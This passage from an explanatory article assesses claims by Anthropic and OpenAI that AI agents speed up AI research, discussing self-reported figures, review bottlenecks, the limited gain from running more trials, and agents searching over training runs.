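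Both companies measured their own work, so these figures are not independent checks on each other. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that direct evidence has to come from within AI companies. Outsiders therefore have little to test the claims against.

More AI work doesn't necessarily mean faster progress, as TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* points out about OpenAI's figures. At Anthropic, human review of code has become the bottleneck. If writing code takes 60% of a project's time, using AI to speed up that part can make the project at most 2.5 times as fast.

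If agents let engineers run ten times as many trials of the same setup, that adds only 3.3 bits of selection. Agents could contribute much more by finding redesigns that change the odds, but people still seem to do most of that work. OpenAI's researchers mainly credited humans with the key ideas behind its recent models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, though one researcher who worked on the first stage of training said an agent had suggested important ideas. Agents also completed fewer than a third of the tasks that involved building training and evaluation environments.

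An agent that launches several training runs, compares their scores and keeps the best settings is searching among options. Gradient descent produced the model inside that agent, so a trained system is optimizing another round of training. The search may take place in text and code instead of within a forward pass. OpenAI's success rates don't show how often its agents make these comparisons, and an agent can answer a technical question or watch for a failed run without making any.
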